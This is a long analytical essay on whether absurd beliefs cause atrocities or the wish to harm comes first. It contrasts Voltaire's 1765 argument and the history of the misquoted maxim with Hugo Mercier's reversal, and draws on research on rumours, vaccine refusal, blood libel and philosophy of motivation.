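# Do absurd beliefs cause atrocities, or does the wish to harm come first? Voltaire's maxim and Mercier's reversal

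## What Voltaire wrote, what Mercier replied, and what would decide between them

Attacks on minorities have often come with accusations, many of them absurd. Medieval Christians accused Jews of poisoning wells and murdering children for their rituals. Early modern courts charged women with flying to meetings with the devil. Historians, psychologists and political scientists disagree about what part such accusations play in the violence. On one view, people harm the accused because they believe the accusation. On the other, people already want to harm the accused, out of a grudge, fear or self-interest, and take up the accusation because it suits that wish.

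English speakers credit Voltaire (1694–1778), the French philosopher and satirist, with the maxim "Those who can make you believe absurdities can make you commit atrocities." In 2020 the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier reversed it: "It is wanting to commit atrocities that makes you believe absurdities." Voltaire did not write the maxim in that form. In 1765 he made an argument about obedience, and Mercier's reversal addresses only part of it.

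### The eleventh letter

Voltaire's maxim comes from a sentence in *Questions sur les miracles*, a series of twenty pamphlets he published anonymously. They take the form of letters, many of them between comic characters. In the eleventh, a theology student writes to a citizen of Geneva named Covelle. After puzzling over why Egyptian historians mention Moses but not the ten plagues, the student explains that faith consists in believing what the understanding cannot believe. Soon afterwards he writes, in the French of the 1879 edition of Voltaire's *Œuvres complètes*, "Certainement qui est en droit de vous rendre absurde est en droit de vous ..." This literally means "Certainly, whoever is entitled to make you absurd is entitled to make you unjust."

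The maxim is one step in a longer argument. The student grants, tongue in cheek, that Christians believe by faith things that look absurd to their intelligence, and asks only that they not sacrifice their reason in how they live. He then recalls people who refused this separation and told the faithful that, having believed impossible and contradictory things on command, they must now do unjust things on command too. He says ironically that these people reasoned wonderfully, but he has a serious point, because their demand does follow from what the faithful have conceded. He argues that God put intelligence in the mind and justice in the heart, and that a person who does not use the first to resist an order to believe the impossible has no ground for using the second to resist an order to do wrong. Once one faculty of the soul is tyrannized, the others must be too, and the student concludes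 that this has produced all the religious crimes that have flooded the earth.

Most of this concerns what a person may refuse without being inconsistent. *En droit* means "entitled", and the next step in the French is "vous ne devez point", you ought not to resist. English translators have tended to turn this claim about what believers ought to do into a prediction of what they will do. WIST's *Questions sur les miracles* (2008), an entry in an online quotation collection, translates "en droit" as "able" and has the believer who "will not resist" the order to do wrong. Only the student's last sentence, on the crimes of religion, is plainly a causal claim about history.

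The argument has some force as a point about consistency against anyone who defends blind obedience as such. It is weaker as psychology, because people do divide their obedience. A villager can believe that the sun stood still for Joshua because a priest says so, and still refuse to kill a neighbour when the same priest tells him to. The student's advice would be pointless if people couldn't do this. Whether obedience in belief spreads to obedience in conduct is an empirical question, which reasoning about God's gifts to the mind and the heart can't settle.

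A few lines after the maxim, on the next page of the letter, Voltaire wrote that whenever people have thought it expedient to murder private persons or princes of another sect, they have always used the Gospel verse in which Jesus says he brings a sword and not peace. In this account, people first find murder expedient and then use scripture to serve that end. This is very nearly Mercier's view, which is supposed to overturn the maxim.

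Voltaire's other writings also contain both ideas. *Voltaire and the Paradoxes of Fanaticism*, by the philosopher Roderick Nicholls, shows that he thought superstition, which for him covered the creed of almost every religion, was necessary for fanaticism. He did not think it was enough. Most believers never become fanatics, because their superstition never sets off the feverish conviction of divine guidance that he called enthusiasm. Leaders can set it off on purpose, and Voltaire called such leaders knaves. They promise an eternity of pleasure to followers who will assassinate the people they point out, and often they do not believe the promise themselves. So in the same massacre, an absurd belief can move the followers to kill, while their leader wanted the killing before he told them the story.

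### How "atrocities" got into the English

The student's *injuste* covers any wrong, however petty. The stronger word, "atrocities", came later, from other writers. The quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2021), in *Those who can make you believe absurdities can make you commit atrocities*, dates the earliest English examples he found to 1914, when a fictional Voltaire declares that people will go on committing atrocities as long as they go on believing absurdities. By 1933 a writer was calling nearly the same words a formula of Voltaire's, and in 1937 the Indian philosopher Sarvepalli Radhakrishnan used his own version. These early versions link believing to doing, but leave out the person who persuades and gives the orders, on whom the French argument depends.

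Norman Torrey, an American scholar of Voltaire, brought the persuader back into the maxim. His 1960 translation of the letter has "the power to make you believe absurdities" and "the power to make you commit injustices". In 1963, according to O'Toole's chronology, Torrey attributed to Voltaire the dictum that those who can persuade us to believe absurdities can make us commit atrocities. The wording that now circulates appears in 1977.

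It then spread without a reference. Charles Petzold (2006), in *Garbage Cut, Garbage Pasted*, got more than 100,000 Google hits for the phrase and could not find one that cited a work by Voltaire. Interest rose again in February 2021, when Congressman Jamie Raskin quoted the line in closing arguments at Donald Trump's impeachment trial. Nicholas Cronk, in a post for the Voltaire Foundation (2021), then searched all of Voltaire's writings. He found 117 uses of *atrocité*, singular or plural, and 311 of *absurdité*, but no sentence with both plurals. Cronk traced the quotation to Torrey's translation. The translation can explain the persuader in the quotation but probably not the word "atrocities", which it does not contain and which appears 46 years earlier in O'Toole's list.

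A Voltaire specialist writing in a Swiss newspaper had dismissed the line as a hoax, which goes too far. Walter Olson (2020), in *The Origins of a Warning from Voltaire*, makes a fair argument that in the full paragraph the believer becomes unjust because he has fallen under someone's command, and that a reader who remembers this will not be badly misled by the English. But few people who repeat the maxim have the paragraph in mind.

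The meaning of "absurdities" has also changed, and this matters more than the choice between "unjust" and "atrocities". The absurdities in Voltaire's letter are miracles, and believing that the Red Sea parted does not involve accusing anyone now living. In present-day use, the absurdity is usually an accusation against the people who then suffer, such as that they poison wells, kill children or are plotting to destroy us. An accusation that presents a group as evil or dangerous is a *demonising story*, and the group is an *outgroup*, one to which those who tell and hear the story do not belong. A demonising story could lead to violence without any habit of submission, because it contains a reason for violence. Voltaire's mechanism is obedience, so the content of the belief hardly matters, whereas in the modern maxim the content is the mechanism.

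### Mercier's sentence

Mercier reverses the modern version of the maxim in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), which argues that people are not gullible and that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail. His theory is that people check what others tell them, using mental mechanisms he calls open vigilance, and usually don't accept stories that go against what they already think and want. His first chapter opens with the opposing case, that for millennia people have accepted bizarre beliefs and let others talk them into irrational behaviour, "or so it appears". The reversed sentence reached many readers through a review in the *Times Literary Supplement*, which ArtsJournal excerpted in *How We Get Facts To Bend To Our Prejudices* (2020). The reviewer contrasted it with the belief among opponents of Brexit and of Trump that lies had swayed a docile population.

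Strictly, the two sentences do not contradict each other. Voltaire's maxim is about an ability, since it says that whoever can make people believe absurdities can make them commit atrocities. Mercier's sentence is about where absurd beliefs come from. Someone might believe an absurdity because he wanted an excuse, and then, because he believed it, do something worse than he had first wanted. The sentences conflict only if each is read as a claim about what generally happens. That is the sensible reading, since a single contrary case would refute either as a universal law. On the *persuasion-first account*, others talk people into false beliefs about a group, and people harm the group because of those beliefs. On the *motive-first account*, people already want to harm the group and accept the false beliefs because these justify it.

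### Four ways the causes could run

Testing the two accounts against evidence requires defining a few terms. A *belief* is a state of taking something to be true, and a *desire* is a state of wanting something to be true. People need both to act. For example, a thirsty man goes to the well only if he thinks there is water in it. A *motive* is whatever moves a person towards an act, such as a grudge, fear, interest or hatred, and a *prior motive* is one the person has before hearing a particular accusation. A *justification* is a reason that makes an act look permissible, whether the person offers it to others or to himself. *Rationalisation* is the search for reasons to support a conclusion or act that one already favoured on other grounds.

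Suppose a farmer owes money to a lender from an outgroup. He hears that the lender's people have poisoned the wells, and he joins a crowd that burns the lender's house. When asked why, he says they poisoned the wells. He would give that answer whether he acted to save his children from poison or to get rid of his debt, and he may not know which it was. He acts on a desire in either case, so the dispute is over whether his wish to harm this lender depended on the story, not over whether people act on beliefs or on desires.

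The causes could run in at least four ways.

The story may create the wish to harm. The farmer had no ill will toward the lender until he heard about the wells, and without the rumour he would have kept paying.

The wish to harm may come first and determine which story a person believes. On this account, the farmer wanted the debt gone, heard a dozen rumours that year, and believed the one that was useful to him. Without that rumour, he would have found another or acted without one.

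A third cause may produce both the belief and the violence. For example, an epidemic might kill half a village and leave the survivors frightened, angry, and readier to hit someone and to believe strange things. The belief and the violence would then appear together, though neither caused the other. Voltaire's contemporary David Hume explained superstition in much the same way. Nicholls quotes him tracing it to ill health, a gloomy disposition and "the unhappy situation of private or public affairs".

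Finally, absurd beliefs and the wish to harm may feed each other. Mild resentment makes people welcome a rumour, the rumour turns their resentment into hatred, and the hatred makes them more likely to believe the next, wilder rumour. If so, Voltaire and Mercier have each described half of the process, and the open question is how much each half contributes.

### Four tests

The four orders lead to different expectations, and four kinds of comparison can separate them, at least roughly.

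| Causal order | Which came first | Same story, different motives | Same motives, different stories | After people drop the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The story creates the wish | Hostility follows the story | Harm wherever people believe it | Harm only where a demonising story arrives | The wish to harm fades |
| The wish selects the story | Hostility precedes the story | Harm only where the motive exists | Harm everywhere, with different excuses | The wish remains and finds another excuse |
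| A third cause produces both | Both follow some shock | Harm follows the shock, with or without a grudge | Harm follows the shock, whichever story circulates | Little change while the shock lasts |
| Each feeds the other | Some hostility first, more after the story | Most harm where story and motive meet | Worse harm where the story is worse | The wish weakens but does not vanish |

Timing is the easiest of these to look for, but also the easiest to misread. If a village had beaten and boycotted the lender's people for years before anyone mentioned wells, the rumour about wells did not start the hostility, but an older rumour may have. A grudge that counts as a prior motive because it predates this year's accusation may come from an accusation made a century ago and retold by grandparents.

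One could test how the same story affects people with different motives by studying an accusation that reached many places at once, some with a reason to resent the outgroup and some without. If harm occurred only where people had both the story and a motive, each side could claim support. Mercier's defenders could point out that the story led to no harm where people had no grudge. Voltaire's defenders could reply that the grudge led to no harm without the story. Voltaire's own view of fanaticism, in which superstition needs something further to set it off, would also lead us to expect this result. It would rule out the simple form of both accounts, in which either the story or the motive is enough on its own to cause harm.

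A second complication is that a story can bring on violence without changing what anyone wants. If fifty men each want to burn the lender's house and each thinks he is the only one, a rumour that the whole market is repeating lets them find out about one another. This is *coordination*, in which people who already share a wish learn that others share it and act together. So a rise in violence after a broadcast or a sermon is not evidence of persuasion unless we also know that somebody's opinion of the outgroup changed.

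The converse comparison holds the motives fixed and varies the story. For example, two towns might be equally in debt to the same kind of lender, with a tale of ritual murder in only one. If both towns attack, and the attackers differ only in the reasons they give, the tale did little to cause the violence. Real towns seldom match so well, and stories do not spread at random, because people who spread accusations go where they expect a hearing. An accident that carries a story to some places and not others, such as uneven radio reception, is therefore better evidence than even a large number of towns that happened to have the tale.

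Taking the belief away comes closest to testing what people who quote the maxim usually have in mind, that exposing the lie would stop the killing. It is also the hardest comparison to make. People may say they have given up a belief but still hold it, and a correction that fails to stop the violence is little evidence against the maxim if the people who heard it never changed their minds. A story may also leave behind an anger that outlasts the belief, so the wish to harm survives the correction even though the story created it. The clearest support for the motive-first account would be people who sincerely drop the accusation and then attack the same outgroup on some other ground.

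Voltaire thought that correcting false beliefs would help a good deal. His theology student ends by urging Covelle's fellow citizens to speak the truth in all their clubs and assemblies, because Voltaire thought that error never leads to virtue. He compared society to a card game in which cheats rob the dupes while honest onlookers are too discreet to warn them. If Mercier is right, many of the supposed dupes are not really fooled and have their own reasons for going along.

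## Mercier's argument that the wish comes first

Mercier uses an argument about evolution to support his claim that people who seem duped are less fooled than they look. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he credited the argument to the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague. Signalling lasts only if senders and receivers both benefit from it on average. Senders harmed by it would evolve to stop signalling, and receivers harmed by it would evolve to ignore the signals, much as animals that live in caves lose their sight. Humans depend on what others tell them for almost everything they do, so listening must have benefited our ancestors. It could have done so only if they had some way of rejecting claims that would harm them.

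A gazelle that sees wild dogs may jump on the spot, which a sick, old or lame gazelle can't do. The dogs can therefore rely on the display, and both sides avoid a useless chase. A foetus has no such reliable way to signal how much food it needs, so it and its mother both release large amounts of hormones in a contest that neither wins. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to help them find something. Mercier thinks our ancestors were probably suspicious in the same way, and could safely listen more only as they got better at checking what they were told. He rejects the idea that humans started out gullible and grew warier as liars improved.

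### Open vigilance

The first step in open vigilance is plausibility checking, in which a listener compares a claim with what she already believes. If the claim doesn't fit, she is inclined to reject it, but an argument she can follow or trust in the speaker may still persuade her. Her trust depends on whether the speaker is likely to know and whether he has a reason to mislead her. People usually trust a brother, for example, but not when he is playing poker against them and advises them to fold.

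Some of Mercier's evidence comes from laboratory experiments. When people guess the length of the Nile and then see someone else's guess, they move on average a third of the way towards it. When they get a logic puzzle wrong and hear a sound argument for the right answer, they change their minds fairly easily. People become harder to persuade when they are tired or distracted. He also cites the Korean War, in which captors starved and beat prisoners while making them read Mao, and by his account won no real converts. The Nile and puzzle experiments are weak evidence about how people judge accusations against a hated neighbour, because participants have no stake in the answer.

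Mass persuasion lacks most of what might overcome a listener's doubts. Someone looking at a poster in the underground suspects that the advertiser wants her money, can't question him and hasn't time for an argument, so she can only judge whether the message fits what she already thinks. The journalist Harkness (2020), who interviewed Mercier about his book, reports his view that demagogues succeed by appealing to ideas their audience already has, or by repression, and that even Nazi propaganda did not fool most people.

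If this is right, a demonising story spreads only among people who are ready for it. But plausibility checking compares a story with the listener's beliefs, not with her wishes. A villager who has heard all his life that the lender's people hate Christians may find the rumour about the wells plausible even if he owes the lender nothing and bears him no grudge. An older story made him ready to believe the new one. So open vigilance can explain why a wild accusation spreads only among people who are ready for it, without showing that a wish to harm made them ready.

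### Beliefs that change little

Like the anthropologist Dan Sperber, Mercier also distinguishes *intuitive* from *reflective* beliefs. An intuitive belief usually comes from perception or simple testimony, and it guides action directly. If Mercier's wife tells him she will be home tonight, he acts as if he had seen it himself. A person may hold a reflective belief just as confidently, but it has little effect on what he does. Mercier is sure that the Earth spins and orbits the sun, but this belief doesn't make him feel carsick. Many Christians sincerely profess that God knows everything, yet in everyday life they picture him attending to one prayer at a time.

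His main example is the conspiracy theorist. An employee who has seen her boss shredding documents and suspects a crime keeps quiet, or contacts a journalist anonymously, because she is afraid. People who say that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 publicly accuse an agency they consider all-powerful and murderous. They may be sincere, but they have not drawn the obvious conclusion that it might kill them.

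Harkness describes a similar case from the 2016 US election. Websites claimed that Hillary Clinton and other politicians ran a paedophile ring in the basement of a Washington pizza restaurant. The restaurant received threats, and one man arrived with a gun. Most of those who said they believed the story did no more than leave one-star reviews. Mercier thinks such a belief can remain "essentially inert" if people don't work out what follows from it.

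Mercier still thinks these people believe what they say, and ordinary usage supports him. In *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, which had over 5,000 participants in 22 countries, people did not require someone's actions to match his words before counting him as a believer. So anyone who quotes Voltaire's maxim is probably using "believe" both for beliefs that, if Mercier is right, move people to act and for beliefs that mostly don't.

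The interviewer suggested to Mercier that this was something of a bait-and-switch, since a theory about how carefully people judge claims had turned out to exempt the silly ones. Mercier largely agreed. He said that people are less vigilant about beliefs that don't matter to them, and that such beliefs can still have dramatic consequences for society. This matters for atrocities because when someone wrongly believes that a defenceless minority poisons wells, the harm falls mostly on the minority. If people check claims in proportion to how much an error would hurt them, they will check accusations against the weak least carefully.

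The example of the fearless accuser is also hard to apply to persecution. Someone who really believed that the CIA murders its critics would be afraid to say so publicly, but someone who really believed that the family across the street was murdering children would try to stop them, and might use violence if the courts did nothing. A crowd that attacks people it accuses of child murder is therefore behaving as sincere believers would, so Mercier needs some other reason to think that the wish to harm came first.

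### Many excuses for the same act

In *Do Cultural Misbeliefs Cause Costly Behavior?*, Mercier and Altay (2022) discuss cultural misbeliefs, which are false beliefs that spread widely from person to person, such as rumours and conspiracy theories. They argue that people hold most of these reflectively, and that the beliefs rarely cause costly behaviour directly. Like the restaurant's reviewers, believers usually do less than they would if they believed intuitively. People in different cultures also justify similar behaviour with different misbeliefs, which suggests to Mercier and Altay that the behaviour comes first and the belief is secondary.

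Vaccine refusal is the clearest case. In the interview excerpts published as *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, Mercier says that in every society a few per cent of people staunchly oppose vaccination and perhaps 10 to 20 per cent or more hesitate. Their reasons vary. In the West they have recently said the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism. Earlier opponents said inoculation against smallpox would turn people into cows, and elsewhere people say vaccines cause sterility or AIDS. Mercier thinks the dislike is much the same everywhere, because putting something from a sick person or animal into a healthy baby seems wrong to many people, who then adopt whatever justification is available locally.

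He explains bloodletting in a similar way. People seem to find it natural to get something out of a sick body, and learned theories such as Galen's then give them a reason for it. Western doctors' centuries of bloodletting are usually attributed to their trust in Galen and other ancient physicians, but about a third of the world's cultures have practised it, many without ever having heard of Galen. Other cases in the chapter (in *The Cognitive Science of Belief*, edited by Musolino, Sommer and Hemmer) include resistance to condoms and rumours about Coalition air strikes in Iraq.

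In these comparisons the act stays roughly the same while the story varies, which suggests that the story matters less than people think. It is less clear that a wish drives the act instead. Parents who refuse a vaccine want a healthy child, as other parents do, but they expect the injection to do harm. A patient who asks for bleeding thinks that something inside him is making him ill. In both cases a false belief comes first, and people reach it largely on their own. The evidence therefore counts against the power of persuaders, but it doesn't show that desire comes before belief. The equivalent in persecution would be a spontaneous suspicion of strangers, which is as much a fear as a wish to harm.

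A constant dislike also can't explain change. Measles vaccination in England fell for several years after the autism scare began in 1998 and later recovered, while the intuition about needles and babies presumably stayed the same. Even if some people in every society would refuse vaccines whatever they heard, a particular story can change how many do. With massacres, we mostly want to explain the numbers and the timing, because mild hostility between neighbouring groups is common and massacres are rare.

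Some false beliefs also change behaviour without any obvious prior wish. Halla, Liu and Liu, in *The Effect of Superstition on Health*, studied Taiwan's Ghost Month, when many people believe that bad outcomes are more likely. Because the month's dates in the Western calendar change from year to year, they could separate its effect from that of the season. Deaths, hospital admissions and births all fell during the month. The admissions and births moved to other dates, but the fall in deaths was a real reduction. Mercier and Altay could reply that putting off a hospital visit usually takes little sacrifice, and they claim only that misbeliefs *rarely* cause acts that require real sacrifice. Even so, Ghost Month beliefs changed when people went to hospital.

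### False stories as a call to arms

Michael Bang Petersen, a political scientist at Aarhus University in Denmark, has a theory of what false stories do for people who are already hostile. *The Evolutionary Psychology of Conflict and the Functions of Falsehood* (Petersen, Osmundsen and Tooby, 2020) starts from fights between animals. A male deer roars and then walks beside his rival so that each can judge the other's size, and the one likely to lose can leave without being injured. Many animals raise their hair to look bigger. A rival who falls for this loses out, so evolution favours rivals who see through it.

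Humans fight in groups, and a group's strength depends on how many members turn up, how committed they are and whether they act together. A false story that helps the group assemble benefits both tellers and listeners if they are on the same side, so the pressure that limits deception between rivals is weaker within a group. This fills a gap in Mercier's evolutionary argument, which requires listeners to benefit from what they accept. A useful falsehood can meet that requirement as well as a truth can.

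Petersen and colleagues rely heavily on the political scientist Donald Horowitz's *The Deadly Ethnic Riot* (2001), a study of ethnic massacres around the world. Horowitz found that rumours played a key part in the lead-up to riots. The rumours typically said that the enemy was powerful, cared nothing for the group's welfare and was about to attack, and they told of murdered children, poisoned wells and raped women. If these rumours worked simply by persuading people, we might expect those who heard that a powerful enemy was coming to run away. Horowitz argues that a rumour prevails "because it orders and organizes action-in-process." By repeating it, people find out who else is ready and agree on what to do and to whom.

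This explains several odd features of such stories. Real events are seldom gruesome enough to seize everyone's attention at once, so exaggeration helps. The alleged crimes tend to happen in secret or far away, where nobody can easily refute them, and a teller can protect his reputation by adding that he doesn't know whether the story is true. Petersen and colleagues think that once people see a conflict as one that only one side can win, they suspend their usual checks on stories that favour their own side, and ask how many others are ready to act rather than whether the enemy is really dangerous.

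A strange belief can also prove loyalty. Hardly anyone would arrive independently at the idea that Jews bake bread with the blood of murdered babies, so a person who repeats it shows that he belongs among antisemites. He also makes himself unacceptable to everyone else, which assures his allies that he has nowhere else to go. Mercier calls this tactic burning bridges and says that new recruits to radical movements use it too. People may even take a leader's blatant lies as a sign of dominance, because he is openly defying those who know better.

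Petersen and colleagues present all this as hypotheses and say they don't offer firm evidence for them. Horowitz observed that more gruesome rumours were followed by longer and bloodier massacres. Petersen and colleagues take the rumours to be proposals for how much violence to commit, made by people who already have violence in mind. But we would see the same pattern if worse stories made people angrier. To separate these explanations, we would need to know how angry people were before they heard the rumours.

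*When Superstition Outperforms Truth* (Hajikhameneh, 2026) provides some experimental support for the idea that false beliefs hold groups together. Participants passed beliefs on to later generations, and those who held superstitious beliefs were more likely to make sacrifices and form effective groups, which contributed the most to a common good. The experiment involved peaceful cooperation, so it tells us little about hatred. But it suggests that a false belief can make people willing to make sacrifices, which is some evidence against the idea that such beliefs usually have little effect on behaviour.

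### Why anyone needs an excuse

Mercier's position seems contradictory. If false beliefs have little effect on what people do, it is hard to see what use they are as justifications, for example to a man who is going to burn down the lender's house anyway.

One answer is that the excuse is for other people. The man has neighbours, a priest and perhaps a magistrate to face, and the story about the wells lets him present theft as defence of the village, whether or not he believes it himself. This is plausible, and economists have a related idea, a market for rationalisations in which people seek out reasons for what they already want to do. But the excuse works only if it changes what other people do. If neighbours who would have stopped a thief stay indoors for an avenger, some of them must have taken the accusation at least half seriously. On this answer, the attackers' wish still comes first,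 but the story persuades the bystanders. That is a large concession to the persuasion-first account, because a massacre often needs bystanders who will leave the attackers alone.

The neighbours may not believe the story either. They may stay indoors because they fear the crowd, or because they too would like the lender gone and are glad of a respectable reason to do nothing. In that case the story is only a pretext that everyone recognises and nobody challenges. A public refutation by someone they trust would help show whether they believed it, since those who did should then come out to protect the lender.

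The second answer comes from the theory of coordination. A rumour can signal that tonight is the night to attack even if nobody believes it, as a whistle starts a race. This removes the contradiction, because an idle belief can still be a useful signal. But it makes the details of the story hard to explain. If only the signal mattered, any agreed phrase would do, and the story would not need dead children. Petersen and colleagues reply that horror attracts attention and shows how much force the tellers have in mind. It seems at least as likely that horror works because it frightens and enrages people who think the story may be true.

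Mercier allows that some accusers reason their way to real conviction. In 1144 people in Norwich found the body of a twelve-year-old boy, and the town's Jews came under suspicion of ritual murder. Mercier (2019) describes the accusers' reasoning in *Blatant bias and blood libel*. One hand and one foot seemed to have nail marks, which suggested crucifixion. A real crucifixion would have marked both hands and both feet, so the accusers concluded that the Jews had disguised the crime by doing only half of it, and they took this cunning as further proof of guilt. Mercier says that such biased reasoning can have disastrous consequences in practice if nobody corrects it. On this account, prior hostility biases the reasoning, and the resulting belief then causes harm of its own. This is closer to causation in both directions than to his simple reversal of the maxim.

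### Trusting people who should know

Plausibility checks work well for a claim that there are elephants in the garden, but badly for a claim that the wells are poisoned. A villager can't test the water for an invisible poison or observe what the lender's people do at night, so he has to ask who would know. If the priest says that the wells are poisoned, and the magistrate has confessions, open vigilance would lead the villager to believe them, since both seem competent and neither has an obvious reason to lie to him. He may never learn that the magistrate got the confessions by torture, or it may not trouble him if he does. Mercier accepts that people depend on sources they trust, and says that they more often trust too little than too much. But people who generally trust too little can still trust a particular priest a great deal.

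Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete, in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, challenge the evolutionary argument more directly. People often can't see what a custom or belief is for, so to benefit from accumulated culture they have to accept a good deal on faith. How much they should accept depends on whether it is worse to disbelieve something true or to believe something false. Disbelieving a true warning can easily be worse than believing a false one. Someone who ignores a true warning that a well is poisoned dies, whereas believing a false one only means walking further for water. Evolution should therefore have left people readier to believe bad news than good, including demonising stories, which warn of danger.

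Repetition alone can also get claims past people's checks. The philosophical paper *Belief* draws on forty-five years of research in which people became more likely to accept a claim, even a conspiracy theory, after meeting it repeatedly. Mercier could rightly answer that agreeing with a statement in a laboratory is very different from acting on it. But he also argues that people's existing beliefs are their first defence against manipulation, and they may have acquired some of those beliefs through repetition.

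The psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments show how trust can lead to harm. Volunteers at Yale gave a stranger what they thought were dangerous electric shocks because a scientist in a white coat told them to. Mercier points out that the usual figure of about 60 per cent who went all the way is probably inflated, since those who suspected a trick were the most likely to continue. Among those with no doubts, only about a quarter did. The scientist also had to insist that the research was important and that he took responsibility. Mercier concludes that the volunteers did not obey blindly, and he seems to be right. But the quarter who believed in the shocks and went on to the end had no grudge against the man in the next room. They were willing to hurt him because someone they had reason to trust gave them a false account of what they were doing. Their behaviour fits both the persuasion-first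 account and Voltaire's worry about obedience.

### Motives found after the event

The motive-first account is also too easy to confirm. Neighbours nearly always have something against each other, whether a debt, a boundary dispute or an insult at a wedding, so a historian who looks for a prior motive for a massacre will nearly always find one. If he found none, he could still infer from the killings that the attackers hated their victims, but that would be circular, because the hatred is supposed to explain the killings.

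A motive can explain the violence only if we can identify it without looking at the violence. Records of debts from before the rumour would do, as would a boycott or a survey of opinion. But if half the towns in a region owed money to the same lenders and only three attacked them, debt doesn't explain why those three did. The persuasion-first account faces the same difficulty, because rumours are as common as grudges and most don't lead to violence.

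Mercier's distinction between intuitive and reflective beliefs carries a similar risk, since it would be empty if a belief counted as intuitive whenever the believer acted on it and reflective whenever he didn't. Mercier does offer independent signs, such as whether the believer is afraid and whether he has seen anything for himself. The man who took a gun to the pizza restaurant is a problem for the second sign, because he acted on the same kind of hearsay as the believers who stayed at home and wrote reviews. Mercier can fairly reply that this was one man among a great many believers. But a rumour that moves one listener in ten thousand can still get people killed, and a theory of what most believers do won't identify that listener beforehand.

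## Whether beliefs or desires drive action

Philosophers have debated since the eighteenth century whether desires move people to act and beliefs only guide them. Even if this view is right, and every attacker wanted something, it doesn't settle whether the wish to harm came before the absurd belief, as Mercier claims, or after it.

### Hume and the wish for revenge

David Hume gave the classic statement of the view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he set out to prove that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will". Reasoning, he argued, either compares ideas, as in arithmetic, or discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and the total wouldn't move him otherwise. Knowing that one thing causes another doesn't concern someone who is indifferent to both. A villager who learned that the well was poisoned,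 but didn't care whether anyone died, would do nothing about it.

Hume did think that a change of belief could end a desire. Someone may want a fruit because he supposes that it tastes good, and Hume thought that he stops wanting it when he learns that it doesn't. Anger can depend on a belief in the same way. Hume observed that when someone injured him he often wanted that person to suffer, whether or not he would gain by it, and he counted the desire to punish enemies among the natural instincts, along with hunger. But nobody knows by instinct who his enemies are. The farmer in the earlier example wants revenge on the lender only if he believes that the lender, or the lender's people, have wronged him. If he got that belief from a rumour, the rumour also caused his wish for revenge, and on Hume's theory he should lose the wish when he loses the belief. The persuasion-first account predicts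 the same thing.

Almost every parent wants his children to live, whether or not he has heard a rumour. He wants to burn down the lender's house only when he also believes that the lender is poisoning the water. A follower of Hume can therefore accept that there is a desire behind every attack and still think that a lie caused it. Greed is different because the farmer's wish to be rid of his debt depends on his true belief that he owes money, not on the rumour about the water. So Mercier's reversal is easier to defend when attackers stood to gain than when they acted out of fear or revenge.

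The philosopher Donald Davidson gave Hume's idea its best-known modern form in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). In his account, a person's reason for an act consists of a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind and a belief that this act is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Davidson called the attitude a "pro attitude" because it also covers moral convictions and passing whims, not only ordinary desires.

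An act needs both the attitude and the belief, so it makes little sense to ask which of them caused the fire. But we can ask which one made the attackers different from people who stayed at home, and the earlier comparisons of stories and motives were meant to answer that.

Davidson also pointed out that someone can have a reason for an act and perform it, but not for that reason. He concluded that a reason explains an act only if it causes it. The farmer may sincerely believe the accusation and want to protect his children, but burn the house because of the debt. Proof that he believed the accusation therefore wouldn't prove that his belief caused him to burn the house.

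Some philosophers think that a belief can move a person without any prior desire. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that some desires, such as hunger, come over us, but that we arrive at others by seeing a reason to act. Someone who sees that a stranger is in pain may help for that reason alone. If we then say that he wanted to help, we only mean that the stranger's pain moved him. In the same way, a belief that something is right or dangerous might by itself make a person act. Hume's defenders reply that the same belief does not move other people, so those it moves must differ from them in something besides belief. Hume himself thought that people mistake calm desires, such as the love of life or kindness to children, for reason because they hardly feel them.

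If Nagel is right, a demonising story could lead someone to violence even if they had no relevant desire beforehand. But the persuasion-first account doesn't depend on his view, because almost everybody already has the desires that make a rumour about poison alarming. His view also wouldn't refute the motive-first account, since a grudge could still determine which accusations people believe.

### Excuses before the act

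A wish to harm someone is often not enough to make people act, because most people also think it wrong to burn down a house. The American sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza explained how people get round such convictions in "Techniques of Neutralization" (1957), an article about juvenile delinquents. They argued that delinquents shared ordinary morality but made exceptions to it, much as a soldier thinks that killing is wrong except in war. Their evidence was that delinquents often felt guilty, admired honest people and had rules about whom they could rob. They used it to dispute the view of some sociologists that delinquents had their own moral code, which approved of what respectable people condemned.

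Sykes and Matza listed five kinds of excuse that delinquents make: they deny responsibility, deny that they hurt anyone, deny that the person they hurt was really a victim, accuse their accusers of hypocrisy, or say that they owed more to their friends than to the law. A demonising story, such as that the victim poisoned the wells, lets attackers use the third excuse by calling the attack a punishment. Sykes and Matza's own examples of this excuse included attacks on minority members who, the attackers said, had got "out of place".

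Sykes and Matza argued that people make excuses before an offence as well as afterwards, and that the earlier excuses make the offence possible. If so, a boy who steals already had some wish to steal, as the motive-first account says, but wouldn't have done it without the excuse. The excuse didn't create the desire, but it helped cause the theft by removing an obstacle. Someone can therefore accept Mercier's sentence as it stands and still think that demonising stories get people killed.

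The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, explain how to recognise a reason that someone adopted because it suited him. They say a person rationalises when something that isn't evidence for a conclusion, such as his own interest, makes him favour it and also biases his search for a justification that leaves that influence out. Their example is Dana, who gets a $20 bill in her change from a newspaper seller instead of a $1 bill. To justify keeping it, she thinks that a man who can't count shouldn't be selling papers, that he sold her wet ones last week, and that almost everyone keeps the wrong change. She would have thought it plainly wrong if she had seen someone else keep the money.

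The definition excludes deliberate lies. A farmer who makes up the story about the wells to fool a magistrate isn't rationalising, because he doesn't accept it himself. For sincere cases, Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest two tests. The first is whether the person would have kept the conclusion without these justifications, either by finding others or by giving up trying to justify it. If the farmer sincerely believed the story, we would ask whether he would still have approved of the fire had there been no rumour. The second is whether the justifications would have satisfied someone with no stake in the matter. Here we would ask whether the rumour would have convinced the farmer if he had owed nothing.

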